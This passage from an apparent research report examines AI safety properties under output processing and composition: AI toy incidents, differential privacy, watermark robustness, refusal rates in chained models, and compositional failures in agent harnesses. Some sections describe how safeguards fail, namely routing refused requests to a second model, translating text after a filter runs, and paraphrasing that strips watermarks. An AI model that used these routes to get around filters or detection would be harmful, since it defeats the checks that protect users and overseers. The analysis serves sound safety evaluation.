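Such direct evidence is rare, and people often guess without it. The OECD's *AI Teddy Bear Toy Pulled After Giving Harmful Instructions to Children* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, attributes Kumma's instructions on lighting matches to GPT-4o, but PIRG recorded those instructions on Mistral Large. The entry is labeled "AI generated", so a language model probably merged the two failures. Anyone using the database to compare the safety of models would attribute this failure to the wrong company.

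### Suspension and return

PIRG published its findings on November 13, 2025, and FoloToy soon suspended sales. On November 14, PIRG announced that OpenAI had suspended FoloToy for violating its policies (CP24, 2025). The bear was back on sale by the end of the month (Malay Mail, 2025). FoloToy said it had carried out a deep, company-wide safety audit in the meantime.

Reporters then disagreed about which model the bear was using. The news agency AFP, citing FoloToy's website, reported that Kumma now ran on a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Futurism found two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on the page where customers choose a model, which suggested that the suspension was already over. Gizmodo found a statement on FoloToy's site that its toys were "powered by GPT-4o".

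All three accounts could be true if FoloToy offered several models or updated some pages before others. Whether or not the suspension worked as a control, it left outsiders unsure which model the toy was using with children. A published safety score for GPT-4o or GPT-5.1 is of little use to parents who can't find out whether the bear uses either model.

### The 2026 toy tests

In January 2026, the children's media nonprofit Common Sense Media (2026) reported similar problems in its own assessment of AI toys, including mature topics, risky advice and unsafe role-play. It blamed a mismatch between models trained on adult internet content and packaging aimed at children. In March, PIRG reported on how toy makers get access to models. It found more than 20 toys that used OpenAI's technology, according to da Costa's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*. PIRG's researchers also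 built chatbots for a teddy bear in 15 minutes, and the major AI companies asked them for little more than an e-mail address and a credit card.

Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) describes PIRG's tests of seven toys, published in November in "Trouble in Toyland 2026". Two of the toys, a stuffed panda from GoLabs and a plastic bunny from Alilo, discussed sex explicitly and explained where people usually keep hazardous objects at home. The panda listed ten places to look for knives. Both toys' filters became less reliable as conversations went on, as Kumma's had a year earlier.

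Alilo markets its bunny for children as young as three. The bunny had also given explicit answers in PIRG's tests the year before, and Alilo said afterward that it was carrying out a rigorous review. PIRG concluded from the new results that any fixes Alilo had made were not enough.

Kumma did much better this time, cutting off inappropriate conversations even when they ran long. FoloToy might have added a filter, rewritten Kumma's instructions or switched to a newer model, and the test can't show which. This matters to other toy makers because they could copy a filter that works, but if the improvement came from a newer model, another change of model could undo it.

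Some of the problems were unrelated to language. The Ropet Kamomo, a robotic pet, unexpectedly took photos of a researcher, even in a mode that its maker claims prevents new photos. The toy would have this fault even if its model passed every test of its answers.

A test of seven toys, two of which failed, is too small to establish a failure rate for AI toys. Even if PIRG had picked the seven at random, the true rate could be anywhere from 4% to 71%. PIRG was also looking for problems, as consumer groups should. Child-safety groups counted more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's US site alone, so most of the market went untested.

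NBC News ran its own tests that month. *AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the Contixo AI Pixie-Paw, a plush cat that its maker advertised for children as young as three, described sexual violence and massacres in graphic detail. The massacres included the mass killings of Rohingya people in Myanmar and the Soviet execution of Polish prisoners in the Second World War. Other toys in the test switched to Mandarin without warning or struggled to spell "apple".

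The cat's answers about history seem to have been broadly accurate. An adult who asks a chatbot about the Rohingya genocide should get such an answer, and a refusal would count as a fault in an ordinary safety test. The cat's wrapper may not have altered the model's text at all, but the toy is for three-year-olds, and answers for them must leave out things that answers for adults can include. A developer can truthfully report that its model handles such questions well, but that doesn't show that the model is suitable for the toy.

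That also applies to Kumma's answer about knives, since telling an adult that knives are usually in a kitchen drawer is harmless. "Undoing the safety training" may be the wrong description of both cases, because the model was trained for a different audience and the deployer failed to add what a child needs. PIRG's lead researcher, R.J. Cross, complained to Daily Voice that some AI companies say their chatbots aren't for children, but leave safety to the toy makers they allow to use the technology.

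Retailers reacted faster than they had the year before. Walmart, Target and Macy's agreed to remove the Contixo cat from their online stores after NBC contacted them. Amazon, which had sold NBC the cat, didn't respond at first. Belsky (2026) reported in *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* on November 20 that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's had pulled the toys PIRG flagged. Three days later, more than 150 organisations and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling chatbot toys for children until independent tests showed they were safe.

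*Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that Amazon had removed most of them by early December, but eBay had not followed. Amazon removed toys from Contixo, Alilo and GoLabs, and also from Curio, whose rocket had done comparatively well in PIRG's 2025 conversations. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reported that Amazon now requires brands that sell AI toys to get approval in advance and meet extra safety and privacy requirements. Rachel Franz of the children's advocacy group Fairplay told Giella that it was still unclear how the approval would work, and that a few toys had slipped through.

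AI companions marketed to adults remain on sale at Amazon. The coalition had found many listings there that promoted a toy for children as young as three but had an age setting of 16 to 18. If Amazon relies on that setting to decide which products need approval, a seller could avoid the check without changing the toy.

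## Which safety properties survive processing of the output?

Warnings, facts and watermarks survive some rewrites but not others, so a deployer has to test each wrapper. A few properties don't need that test because they are proven to hold whatever a script or second model does to the output. The best known is *differential privacy*, which limits how much published results can reveal about any one person whose data went into them.

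### Differential privacy

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that a statistical database should reveal nothing about a person that outsiders could not learn without it. Dwork proved in *Differential Privacy* that a formal version of this goal is impossible. *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with an imaginary smoker, Rick, who takes part in a medical study in the early 1950s. The study finds that smoking causes lung cancer, and Rick's insurer, which knows that he smokes, raises his premiums. The finding harms Rick, but the researchers would have reached it without him. Differential privacy therefore limits only what others can learn from the inclusion of Rick's record.

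Let D and D′ be two databases that differ in one person's record, and let M be any procedure that uses some randomness and publishes a result. M could be the training of a language model, for example. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair of databases and every set E of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ E]

If ε is 0, every result is equally likely with or without Rick's record, so the results reveal nothing about him. They also reveal nothing about anyone else, which makes them useless. Larger values of ε allow more accurate results but provide less privacy.

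A survey technique from 1965 shows how this works. To answer an embarrassing yes-or-no question, each person secretly flips a coin. They tell the truth if it lands tails, and otherwise flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone whose true answer is yes will say "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone whose true answer is no will say "yes" with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. A single "yes" is weak evidence, but the totals are still informative. If 40% of a large group say "yes", the true answer is yes for about 30% of them, since 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.40.

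The *post-processing theorem* states that if M is ε-differentially private, then so is g(M(D)), for any g that does not itself depend on the database. To prove it, take any set E of processed results. Its *preimage*, written g⁻¹(E), is the set of all unprocessed results that g turns into something in E. The processed result lands in E exactly when the unprocessed one lands in g⁻¹(E), so

Pr[g(M(D)) ∈ E] = Pr[M(D) ∈ g⁻¹(E)]
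≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ g⁻¹(E)]
= e^ε · Pr[g(M(D′)) ∈ E]

The middle step works because the definition covers every set of results, including g⁻¹(E). The proof also extends to a g that makes random choices, such as a language model. Using such a g is equivalent to picking a fixed function at random. The inequality holds for each fixed function, so it also holds for their average.

A humanizer, a translator or a future model can process the output of a differentially private algorithm without weakening its privacy guarantee. *Differentially Private Filtering* (2012) points out that *information theory*, the mathematics of how much one thing reveals about another, has a similar rule. Under that rule, the *data processing inequality*, processing a message cannot add information about its source.

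A privacy guarantee that lacked this property would be worth little, because anyone who received the output could run g at home. Yet some published definitions do lack it, as Räisä, Koskela and Honkela (2025), in *Accuracy-First Rényi Differential Privacy and Post-Processing Immunity*, prove. The weakness comes from allowing the limit to fail for some results, provided that those results are rare. Suppose the limit on the ratio is 3 and it may fail 1% of the time. With invented numbers:

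| Result | Probability with Rick's record | Probability without it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 20% |
| B | 1% | 0% |
| C | 39% | 80% |

Only B breaks the limit, and it occurs 1% of the time, so the procedure passes. Suppose a script then shortens A and B to the same text. That text appears 61% of the time with Rick's record and 20% without it, a ratio of 3.05, which is above the limit of 3. The output now breaks the limit 61% of the time, although the script uses no information about Rick. The usual relaxed form of differential privacy avoids this problem because it adds the 1% to the right-hand side of the inequality, and 0.61 ≤ 3 × 0.20 + 0.01 still holds.

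Processing the output does not raise the limit ε on privacy loss, but each new query to the data does. Fioretto and colleagues prove that publishing two results with limits ε₁ and ε₂ gives a combined limit of ε₁ + ε₂. An app that queries a protected database ten times at ε = 0.1 each therefore has a total limit of 1, however often it rewrites the ten answers.

### Why warnings are different

A required-content property concerns one set of texts, such as the set W of all texts that contain a warning. The user sees a warning only when M(x) is in g⁻¹(W), the set of texts that g maps into W. In the health app, 96 of the 100 answers were in W, but only 6 were in g⁻¹(W). The privacy proof uses the same preimage step, but differential privacy constrains the probability of every set, including g⁻¹(W), while a warning rate describes only W.

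No required-content property survives every possible g. For example, if g replaces each answer with "OK," it removes every warning the model wrote. Likewise, forbidden-content properties fail if g replaces each answer with a forbidden text. No deployer would ship either script, so the more practical question is which kinds of processing preserve which properties.

Adding text can't remove an existing warning, but it can cancel one, for instance by opening with "You can ignore the standard advice below." It can also easily break a forbidden-content property. Suppose a children's app must never display a child's surname, and the model always writes a placeholder where the name should go. A template that fills in the full name from the user's account breaks the rule in every answer with a placeholder. A transformation can also break such a property without adding new meaning. If a filter looks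 for a list of English words, a translator that runs after it can display all of them in French.

If a model's output contains no banned words, deleting whole words from it will not introduce any. Deletion can still break a rule about meaning. For example, removing the first word of "Never double the dose" reverses the model's advice.

Cutting off the end of an answer, a common kind of deletion, is guaranteed not to raise the rate of harmful output under some definitions of harm. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) defines harmful texts so that once an answer has become harmful, nothing added later can make it harmless. Under this definition, if a complete answer is harmless, so is every version of it that stops early.

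Any upper limit on that rate also carries over. For example, if a tester draws 1,000 answers to one prompt and none is harmful, the standard statistical method that Nazeri and colleagues describe puts the true rate below about 0.53%, with 99% confidence. The limit still holds if the app later cuts each answer to fit a phone screen, but not if a template changes the prompt, because the 1,000 answers were responses to the original prompt.

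The weak point is the definition. For example, an answer might read, "Some websites recommend doubling the dose. That is dangerous." The complete answer is good advice, but a length limit could leave only the first sentence. If that sentence alone is harmful, the definition counts the complete answer as harmful too, and most readers would disagree. The guarantee is valid for content that no later sentence can repair, such as a surname, but it fits medical advice poorly because a correction often follows the harmful statement.

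Guarantees also depend on where in the chain safety is measured. *C-SafeGen* (2026) bounds the probability that a model produces unsafe output under specified generation settings. A second model, called a guardrail, classifies the output as safe or unsafe. The bound does not cover changes made by a rewriter after the guardrail has checked the text. If the deployer moves the guardrail to the end of the chain, it checks the text that the user will receive, but the bound has to be recomputed for the new arrangement.

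Similarity between two systems, unlike a warning rate, survives all processing. To fit a safe system on a phone, Alfarra, Pinneri and colleagues (*Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings*, 2026) trained one model to imitate a larger system made of a model and a guard. They measure the gap between the two systems by *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two assign to any set of answers. They prove that on any test scored between −1 and 1, the two systems' average scores differ by at most twice this distance.

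Running the answer through g and then checking for a warning is such a test, so the theorem also covers wrapped systems. If the distance is 0.01 and the original system shows a warning 90% of the time behind some wrapper, the imitation will show one between 88% and 92% of the time behind the same wrapper. A deployer could then reuse old test results after switching models. But it is hard to show that the distance is that small for whole answers, on the prompts that the deployer's templates produce.

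### How much can a reader learn?

Differential privacy protects people's records. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to knowledge a system should not pass on. It measures how much a reader's beliefs change, rather than whether each answer looks acceptable on its own.

Let q be a question whose correct answer, a\*, the reader should not learn, and let h be everything the reader has got from the model so far. The reader gives a\* a probability of p(a\*|q) beforehand and p(a\*|h,q) afterwards. The *impermissible information leakage* is

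IIL = p(a\*|h,q) · ln( p(a\*|h,q) / p(a\*|q) )

Suppose the shop assistant's private instructions include the largest discount that staff may offer, which is 5, 10, 15 or 20%. A customer who is guessing gives the correct figure a probability of 0.25. If the assistant's replies raise that to 0.9, the leakage is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.25), or about 1.15. If the replies don't change the probability, the leakage is 0.

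The score multiplies the logarithm by the reader's final belief. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 and a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 are both ninefold, but the first scores 1.98 and the second only 0.02, because the final belief in the second case is still close to zero.

A system meets the standard that Glukhov and colleagues call *information censorship* if its expected leakage stays below a chosen limit ε for every set of up to k questions and every reader in a specified group, whatever that reader believed at the start. If each answer separately stays below ε, k separate conversations leak at most kε plus a term for how the answers depend on one another. That term is zero under suitable independence assumptions, so ten answers with a limit of 0.02 each then leak at most 0.2 in total.

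A bound on expected leakage survives post-processing, at least for a reader who draws every correct inference from the text. Suppose the assistant has two equally likely replies. One raises the customer's belief that the secret limit is 20% from 0.25 to 0.45, and the other lowers it to 0.05. The expected leakage is 0.09. If a script replaces both replies with "Please ask in the shop", the belief stays at 0.25 and the leakage is 0. A script that doesn't know the secret can make replies harder to tell apart, but it can't add differences that depend on the secret. Making replies harder to tell apart averages the beliefs they would produce, and because the leakage formula is convex (its graph curves upward), averaging can't raise the expected leakage.

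Processing can increase leakage to real readers because they miss inferences. A customer might learn nothing from a paragraph of dense legal wording until a second model explains it in plain language. A test with that customer would show zero leakage before the rewrite and a lot after it, even though the original contained the same information. A low leakage score measured on a weak reader therefore doesn't guarantee low leakage from the finished system. Differential privacy avoids this problem because its limit on leakage holds even against someone with unlimited computing power.

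### The cost in usefulness

Glukhov and colleagues also describe a simple way to meet the limit, modelled on the coin-flip survey. The system passes on the model's answer with probability t and otherwise returns a fixed safe text, such as an empty reply. If L is the largest expected leakage from a single answer, then

t = min(ε / L, 1)

Suppose L is 1. If the limit for one question is 0.2, then t = 0.2 and the user gets a real answer one time in five. If the same limit has to cover ten independent questions, each gets 0.02 and the user gets a real answer one time in fifty. Unlike an ordinary refusal, the empty reply reveals nothing, because it appears purely at random.

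The system's expected usefulness provably falls to t times its original value if the safe text is worthless to the user. That assumption is pessimistic, since even a fixed text could tell people where to get help.

A further theorem covers every method of meeting the limit, including the random one. An honest user can learn at most ε plus two other terms from an answer. One term depends on how much the user's question differs from the forbidden one, and the other on how much the answer strengthens belief in permitted conclusions. The people who lose most are therefore those with legitimate questions close to a forbidden subject, such as a pharmacist asking which medicines are dangerous together. Someone asking for a soup recipe would lose little from a well-designed method, but would still get empty replies if the system applied the random method to every question.

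L is hard to compute because it is a maximum over all possible questions and all readers in the group. For now, information censorship is more useful as a standard for judging safeguards than as a property a deployer could certify.

### Can a filter judge meaning?

Safety properties that forbid certain content usually concern meaning, so a filter that enforces one has to judge what a text means. In an earlier paper, *LLM Censorship* (2023), Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues argue that this problem is *undecidable* for some texts, meaning that no algorithm can solve it correctly in every case.

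The argument uses Rice's theorem. Under this theorem, if some programs have a certain behavior and others don't, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has that behavior. Language models write programs, and a developer may want to block harmful ones. A filter that judges programs by their behavior therefore can't always be right.

Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem does not strictly apply to real systems, which have limited memory and produce texts of limited length. They reply that the same is true of virus detection, which is still hard in practice. That seems fair for code, but the argument has little force for ordinary prose, since Rice's theorem does not prevent a filter from recognising a violent story.

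The theorem also applies to wrappers, because a script is a program. No tool can correctly decide, for every possible g, whether it preserves warnings. But a particular g can be easy to judge. Anyone who reads the health app's script can see that it removes the last sentence, and could guess that this may remove a warning.

Another result in the 2023 paper does hold for texts of limited length. Suppose a forbidden text still counts as forbidden in any code its reader can undo, and the filter has no information about which codes the reader knows. Then any text could be an encoding of a forbidden one, so the filter must block everything or nothing. This is a very high standard for filters, and most chatbot users have no secret code. The deployer also knows the codes an ordinary wrapper uses, such as translation or compression, and can check the text in its readable form.

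### A second model has knowledge of its own

The post-processing theorem requires that g not depend on the protected data. A deployer can break this condition without noticing. Suppose the shop's first model meets a strict limit on what it reveals about the discount. The deployer adds a rewriter to keep the tone consistent and gives it the same private instructions, so it knows the shop's style. The rewriter can now reveal the discount itself, even though the first model still meets its limit.

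Statistical agencies face a version of this problem when they add noise to their figures for privacy and then adjust the noisy figures to match exact totals that they have to publish. *Congenial Differential Privacy under Mandated Disclosure* (2020) explains that the theorem does not generally cover this adjustment, because only someone with access to the confidential data can make it. Some of these adjustments are private anyway, but each kind needs its own proof.

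Language models make the problem worse because they all have a great deal of general knowledge. A rewriter that has never seen Rick's medical study can still add that smokers get lung cancer more often. Differential privacy doesn't count this as a violation, since the fact doesn't come from Rick's record. But a maker of children's toys would object if the first model avoided telling a child where the knives are and the rewriter added it, because the child would still learn it. A limit on the first model covers only what that model contributes, so the deployer also needs a limit on the rewriter.

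Document retrieval has the same effect. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang note that a defence against leaking memorised training data doesn't help if the system can fetch documents that the user has no right to see. They conclude that people should evaluate privacy for the whole system.

### When several models share the work

Some systems pass a request to another model if the first one refuses. Suppose model A refuses 95% of a set of harmful requests and model B refuses 80% of the same set. If B gets every request that A refuses, the system refuses only the requests that both models refuse, which is at most 80% of the set.

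Out of 100 requests, B refuses 80, so the system can't refuse more than 80. A answers 5. At worst, all 5 are among the 80 that B would have refused, which leaves 75. The system's refusal rate is therefore between 75% and 80%, even though the first model's own rate is 95%. For refusal rates a and b, the general rule is

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ refusal rate ≤ min(a, b)

If the two models' refusals were independent, the system's refusal rate would be 0.95 × 0.80, or 76%. In practice it is probably closer to 80%, because models tend to refuse the same blatant requests. Adding more models can lower the rate further. With three models that each refuse 95%, the system refuses between 85% and 95%.

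Now suppose A and B are filters, and either one can block a request. The system blocks whatever at least one of them blocks, so

max(a, b) ≤ blocking rate ≤ min(1, a + b)

If filter A misses 5% of the requests it should catch and filter B misses 20%, the two together catch between 95% and 100%. They catch 99% if their misses are independent, but only 95% if B catches nothing that A misses. A deployer who multiplies the two miss rates and expects to miss only 1% may be too optimistic.

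The same rule applies to harmless requests. Two filters that each wrongly block 5% of them will together block between 5% and 10%.

The same two models can produce a refusal rate of 75% or 100%, depending on how the deployer connects them. To narrow either range, someone has to record which requests each model refuses, because the two percentages don't show how many requests both refuse. These bounds assume that both models receive the same wording and that one model answers the whole request, so they don't cover models that combine their abilities.

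### Between survival and loss: watermarks

Some watermarks also have proofs of robustness, but only against limited changes. Golowich and Moitra (2024), in *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes*, designed a watermark that provably survives if an opponent inserts, deletes or replaces up to a fixed fraction of the text. *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025) proves a similar result for text that is unpredictable enough. The tolerated fraction is roughly proportional to the seventh power of the required unpredictability, so halving the requirement cuts the tolerated fraction about 128-fold.

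A paraphrase can change most of the words, far more than these theorems cover. *CORE-BREW* (2026), which introduces another watermark, acknowledges that aggressive rewriting can eventually destroy most word-level watermarks, including its own. Whether a watermark could survive every change that preserves meaning is still an open problem.

However, a theorem shows that, under certain assumptions, a long enough series of small edits can remove any watermark while keeping the text's quality. *Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) tested those assumptions on three watermarks and found them unrealistic. After hundreds of edits, other models could still identify which original a text came from. The edits removed the watermark in 26% of cases, but the rate fell to about 10% after people checked that the text's quality was intact.

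This looks much better than the tests in which a single paraphrase removed nearly every watermark, but the studies used different watermarks. Harel-Canada and colleagues also required the quality to stay the same, whereas a cheap humanizer can let it drop.

Milder processing does less damage. In *Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation*, translating text into French and back lowered the detection score by at most 0.065 on the 0.5-to-1 scale.

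Even adding text weakens a mark, because it dilutes the marked words. Suppose a template adds 200 unmarked words, half of them green, to the 200-word answer that scored 5.7 under the green-and-red scheme. The combined text is then 60% green and scores 4.0, which is the detection threshold.

Marks stored outside the text, such as digitally signed metadata, are lost when a script copies only the words. An EU code asks the companies that sign it to combine several kinds of marking, including this metadata, according to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026).

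In the table below, "yes" means that the property survives all processing of that kind, provided any stated condition is met. "No" means that at least one ordinary wrapper breaks it.

| Property | Cutting text | Adding fixed text | Rewriting by a second model | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | No | Yes, unless the new text cancels it | No | One particular passage has to remain |
| AI disclosure | No | Yes, unless the new text contradicts it | No | As for warnings, and humanizers aim to make text pass as human |
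| Watermark | No, short texts carry too little signal | No, unmarked words dilute it | No, though it often survives light edits | Detection depends on how many marked words remain and what share of the text they make up |
| Refusal (withholding an answer) | Yes | Yes, if the new text doesn't contain the answer | No | Cutting can't supply the missing answer, but another model may know it |
| Factual accuracy | No, a lost "not" reverses a claim | Yes, if the new text is true and doesn't change the meaning of the rest | No | Small changes in wording can make a true statement false |
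| Privacy bound (differential privacy) | Yes | Yes, if the new text doesn't depend on the private data | Yes, if the rewriter has no access to the private data | The definition limits every set of outputs, including every preimage |

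## Can parts that are each safe make an unsafe system?

A property is *compositional* if a system always has it when every part does. Differential privacy comes close, because the limits on privacy loss from separate results add up to a limit for the whole. Fairness is not compositional. Dwork and Ilvento (2018) proved in *Fairness Under Composition* that fair parts can form an unfair system, and they also found that parts that look unfair can form a fair one.

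They study *classifiers*, programs that assign people to outcomes such as "admit" or "reject", possibly with some randomness. Under their main definition, a classifier is fair if similar people have similar chances. For any two people u and v, a number D(u, v) between 0 and 1 measures how much they differ in ways relevant to the decision. If p_u and p_v are their chances of a good outcome, the classifier is fair when

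|p_u − p_v| ≤ D(u, v)

for every pair. Like a privacy limit, this kind of fairness survives post-processing, as long as the later steps use only the classifier's verdict. The trouble starts when several classifiers act on the same people.

In one example, two students apply to college. One has a qualification score of 0.5 and the other 0.01, so D is 0.49. A college that admits each student with a probability equal to their score is just within the limit. Now suppose both students apply to two such colleges, which decide independently. Their chances of at least one offer are

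1 − 0.5² = 0.75
1 − 0.99² ≈ 0.02

The gap is now 0.73, far above the permitted 0.49, although each college is still fair by itself. With five colleges, the gap would be 0.92. It would not fall back below 0.49 until the students applied to 71 colleges, when even the weaker student would have just over a 50% chance of at least one offer. Dwork and Ilvento expect real students to apply to perhaps five or ten.

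Fairness does carry over from the parts to the whole under some conditions. If a group of colleges is fair as a whole and gives every applicant at least a 0.5 chance of an offer, it stays fair when another fair college joins that also gives every applicant at least a 0.5 chance. For example, if two students have chances of 0.9 and 0.5 at each college, the gap between them is 0.4. With two colleges, their chances of at least one offer are 0.99 and 0.75, and the gap shrinks to 0.24.

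### When an unfair-looking part makes the system fair

Parts can also interfere with each other by competing. Suppose a job advertiser and a household goods advertiser bid for the only ad space on a web page. Ana and Ben are equally qualified for the jobs, but Ana is more likely to buy household goods. Suppose the household goods advertiser bids on Ana 60% of the time and on Ben 10%, and wins whenever both advertisers bid. The job advertiser bids on each of them 50% of the time. Ana then sees the job ad in 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of visits, and Ben sees it in 0.9 × 0.5 = 45%.

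Each advertiser is fair by the standard of its own task, but two equally qualified people have very different chances of seeing the job ad. Dwork and Ilvento prove that such cases exist for any rule for breaking ties between the bidders. They also cite field studies in which competition for women's attention skewed who saw job ads.

The simpler of the paper's two remedies is for the platform to pick an advertiser at random and run only that advertiser's classifier. With even odds, Ana and Ben would each see the job ad 25% of the time. But more ad slots would stay empty. Ana would see an ad of either kind in 55% of visits instead of 80%.

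The other remedy is to change the classifier of the advertiser that loses ties. If the job advertiser bids on Ana every time and on Ben only 44% of the time, both see the job ad in about 40% of visits. An auditor who tested only the job advertiser's classifier would call it unfair because it treats equally qualified people differently, yet it makes the outcome fair. Dwork and Ilvento conclude that testing individual parts without understanding the whole system can't show whether the system is fair or unfair.

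Testing the whole system can also mislead if the test uses broad averages. In another of their examples, the job advertiser notices that too few women see its ad and raises its bids for women. The household advertiser still outbids it for mothers, so the extra ads go to women without children. Men and women now see the ad equally often, but mothers still rarely see it.

### Spera's theorem

Fairness involves comparing people with each other, so these results do not directly cover a rule like "never publish a customer's address". In *Safety is Non-Compositional*, Spera (2026) proved a similar result about what a system can do.

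The theorem, from March 2026, models a system as a set of *capabilities*, such as searching for flights or sending an e-mail, and a list of rules. A rule fires only when all its preconditions are in the set, and then it adds its results to the set. Starting with a set A and firing every rule that can fire, until the set stops changing, gives the *closure* of A, written cl(A), which contains everything A can lead to.

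Spera illustrates this with a travel assistant that starts with two capabilities, understanding a request and reading the customer's profile. The first round adds flight search, hotel search and a visa check. The second adds price comparison, which needs the profile and both searches. Later rounds add bookings, insurance and an itinerary. After five rounds the assistant has 12 capabilities, including a package discount available only once the flight, hotel and insurance are all in place.

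Some capabilities are forbidden. A set is safe if its closure contains none of them. The theorem states that two safe sets can have an unsafe union, and the proof needs only three capabilities and one rule. As an illustration, suppose a shop has one assistant that can look up customers' addresses (u₁) and another that can post on the shop's public page (u₂). The forbidden capability f is publishing a customer's address, and it requires both u₁ and u₂. Then

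cl({u₁}) = {u₁}
cl({u₂}) = {u₂}
cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}

Each assistant is safe alone, but the two are unsafe together. The joint precondition makes this possible. If every rule had only one precondition, anything the two assistants could reach together could be reached by at least one of them alone, so the union of two safe sets would always be safe.

### How far the theorem reaches

Spera concludes that no architecture that validates its parts individually has a formal guarantee for the whole. This is right if each check ignores the other parts, but the whole can still be checked, because a computer can find its closure quickly. Spera also proves that a group of individually safe agents is unsafe exactly when their combined capabilities include a *minimal unsafe set*, an unsafe set that becomes safe if any member is removed. In the shop, the only such set is {u₁, u₂}. A deployer with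 a complete list of these sets can check a new combination by looking for them.

Testing whether a given set belongs on the list of minimal unsafe sets is also easy, although the paper classes this problem as computationally hard. The test requires computing one closure for the set and one for each version with a single capability removed. Compiling the full list can still take very long, because a large system may have an enormous number of these sets.

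The greater difficulty is knowing the rules. If nobody has thought of the rule that leads from u₁ and u₂ to f, the closure will not contain f, and the system will pass the check. An automated check can work out the consequences of the interactions it is given, but it can't identify interactions that are missing from the list.

Spera examined 900 records of AI agents using several tools and found at least one joint precondition in 42.6% of them (47.4% in one public dataset and 36.5% in the other). These are ordinary dependencies, such as a price comparison that needs two searches, and none is a safety incident. The figure shows that systems often have the structure the theorem requires, but it doesn't measure how often that structure leads to anything forbidden. For the first dataset, an automated rule identified the dependencies. Two people labelled a tenth of those records by hand and agreed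 well with each other, but Spera had not yet completed a planned replication on two more datasets.

Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new. The same effect is known in logic programming and in models of concurrent processes, and security researchers have studied combined privileges for decades. The contribution is applying the mathematics to AI agents. Spera works at Minerva CQ, and a provisional patent covers the methods, so there is a commercial interest in showing that checking individual parts is not enough.

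At least one other theorem in the paper is wrong. Under that theorem, capabilities bring diminishing returns, so adding one to a larger set never gains more than adding it to a smaller one. But in the three-capability example, adding u₂ to an empty set gains one capability, while adding it to {u₁} gains two, u₂ and f. The main theorem doesn't depend on this claim, and anyone can verify its proof by hand.

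The theorem also applies only loosely to rewritten text. In Spera's model, capabilities accumulate and never disappear, whereas the health app's script caused harm by removing a sentence. The app is similar in that it loses most of its warnings only when the script is combined with a model that puts its advice last. But a list of the system's tools would not include these habits of writing and editing.

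### Updates that are safe only separately

The software that supplies an agent's instructions, memory and tools is often called its *harness*. Some agents now update their own harness by saving lessons from earlier tasks, revising their prompt or adding a tool, while the model's weights stay the same. In September 2026, Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested whether updates that are each safe alone can be unsafe together (*Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*).

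Two changes to a banking assistant illustrate the danger. One adds Bob to a group of authorised people. The other records a bank account in the assistant's memory as one the group may access. Bob can't access the account after either change alone, but he can after both.

The researchers generated the updates with existing self-improvement methods and included no attackers. They ran each request with neither update, with each of the two alone, and with both. A case was eligible only if the first three runs were safe and neither update alone spoiled the task. It counted as a failure if the run with both updates broke a safety rule and the record of the agent's actions tied the violation to the combination.

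| Benchmark | Cases tested | Eligible | Unsafe only with both updates | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 600 | 157 | 22 | 14.01% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 182 | 11 | 2 | 18.18% |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,362 | 1,243 | 19 | 1.53% |

There were 43 failures in total. The model was the same in all four configurations, so testing it alone could not have distinguished the safe runs from the unsafe ones. Testing each update separately would also have missed all 43 failures.

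The rates are much less informative than the fact that failures occurred. The 18.18% comes from two failures in 11 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from 2% to 52%. On AgentDojo, all 60 requests were versions of one refund calculation, and every pair of updates included the same new tool, so that tool alone could have caused all 22 failures. Agent Security Bench was broader, with 47 tasks in ten fields, including law, medicine and finance, and it had by far the lowest rate. Zhang and colleagues say they did not set out to estimate how common such failures are in deployed systems.

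Chance may also have produced some of the failures. Suppose an agent misbehaves at random in 5% of runs, regardless of which updates it has. It would pass the first three runs 86% of the time, and in 5% of those cases it would then fail the fourth, which would look like a harmful combination. The researchers guarded against this by examining the tool calls and their effects. Repeating the runs would have been a more direct check, but they do not report doing so.

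Most cases in the first two benchmarks were ineligible. On AgentDojo, 443 of the 600 were ineligible because the original harness or a single update was already unsafe, or because an update alone interfered with the task. Testing updates one at a time is therefore still worthwhile, even though it can't find every problem.

### Why testing every pair is not enough

Zhang and colleagues also tested combinations of three updates, using eight configurations for each. They found 18 cases that testing every pair would have missed, because each update alone and each pair was safe but all three together were not. Of these, 15 were among 138 eligible triples on AgentDojo and 3 were among 578 on Agent Security Bench.

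The number of combinations grows quickly. Suppose a harness has three kinds of component, with n versions or entries of each, and a combination takes at most one of each kind. The number of combinations that involve at least two kinds is

3n² + n³

This is 1,300 for n = 10 and 9,200 for n = 20. Adding one memory creates 120 new combinations to check when there are ten entries of each kind, and 440 when there are twenty. Real agents can also use several memories at once, which would raise the numbers further.

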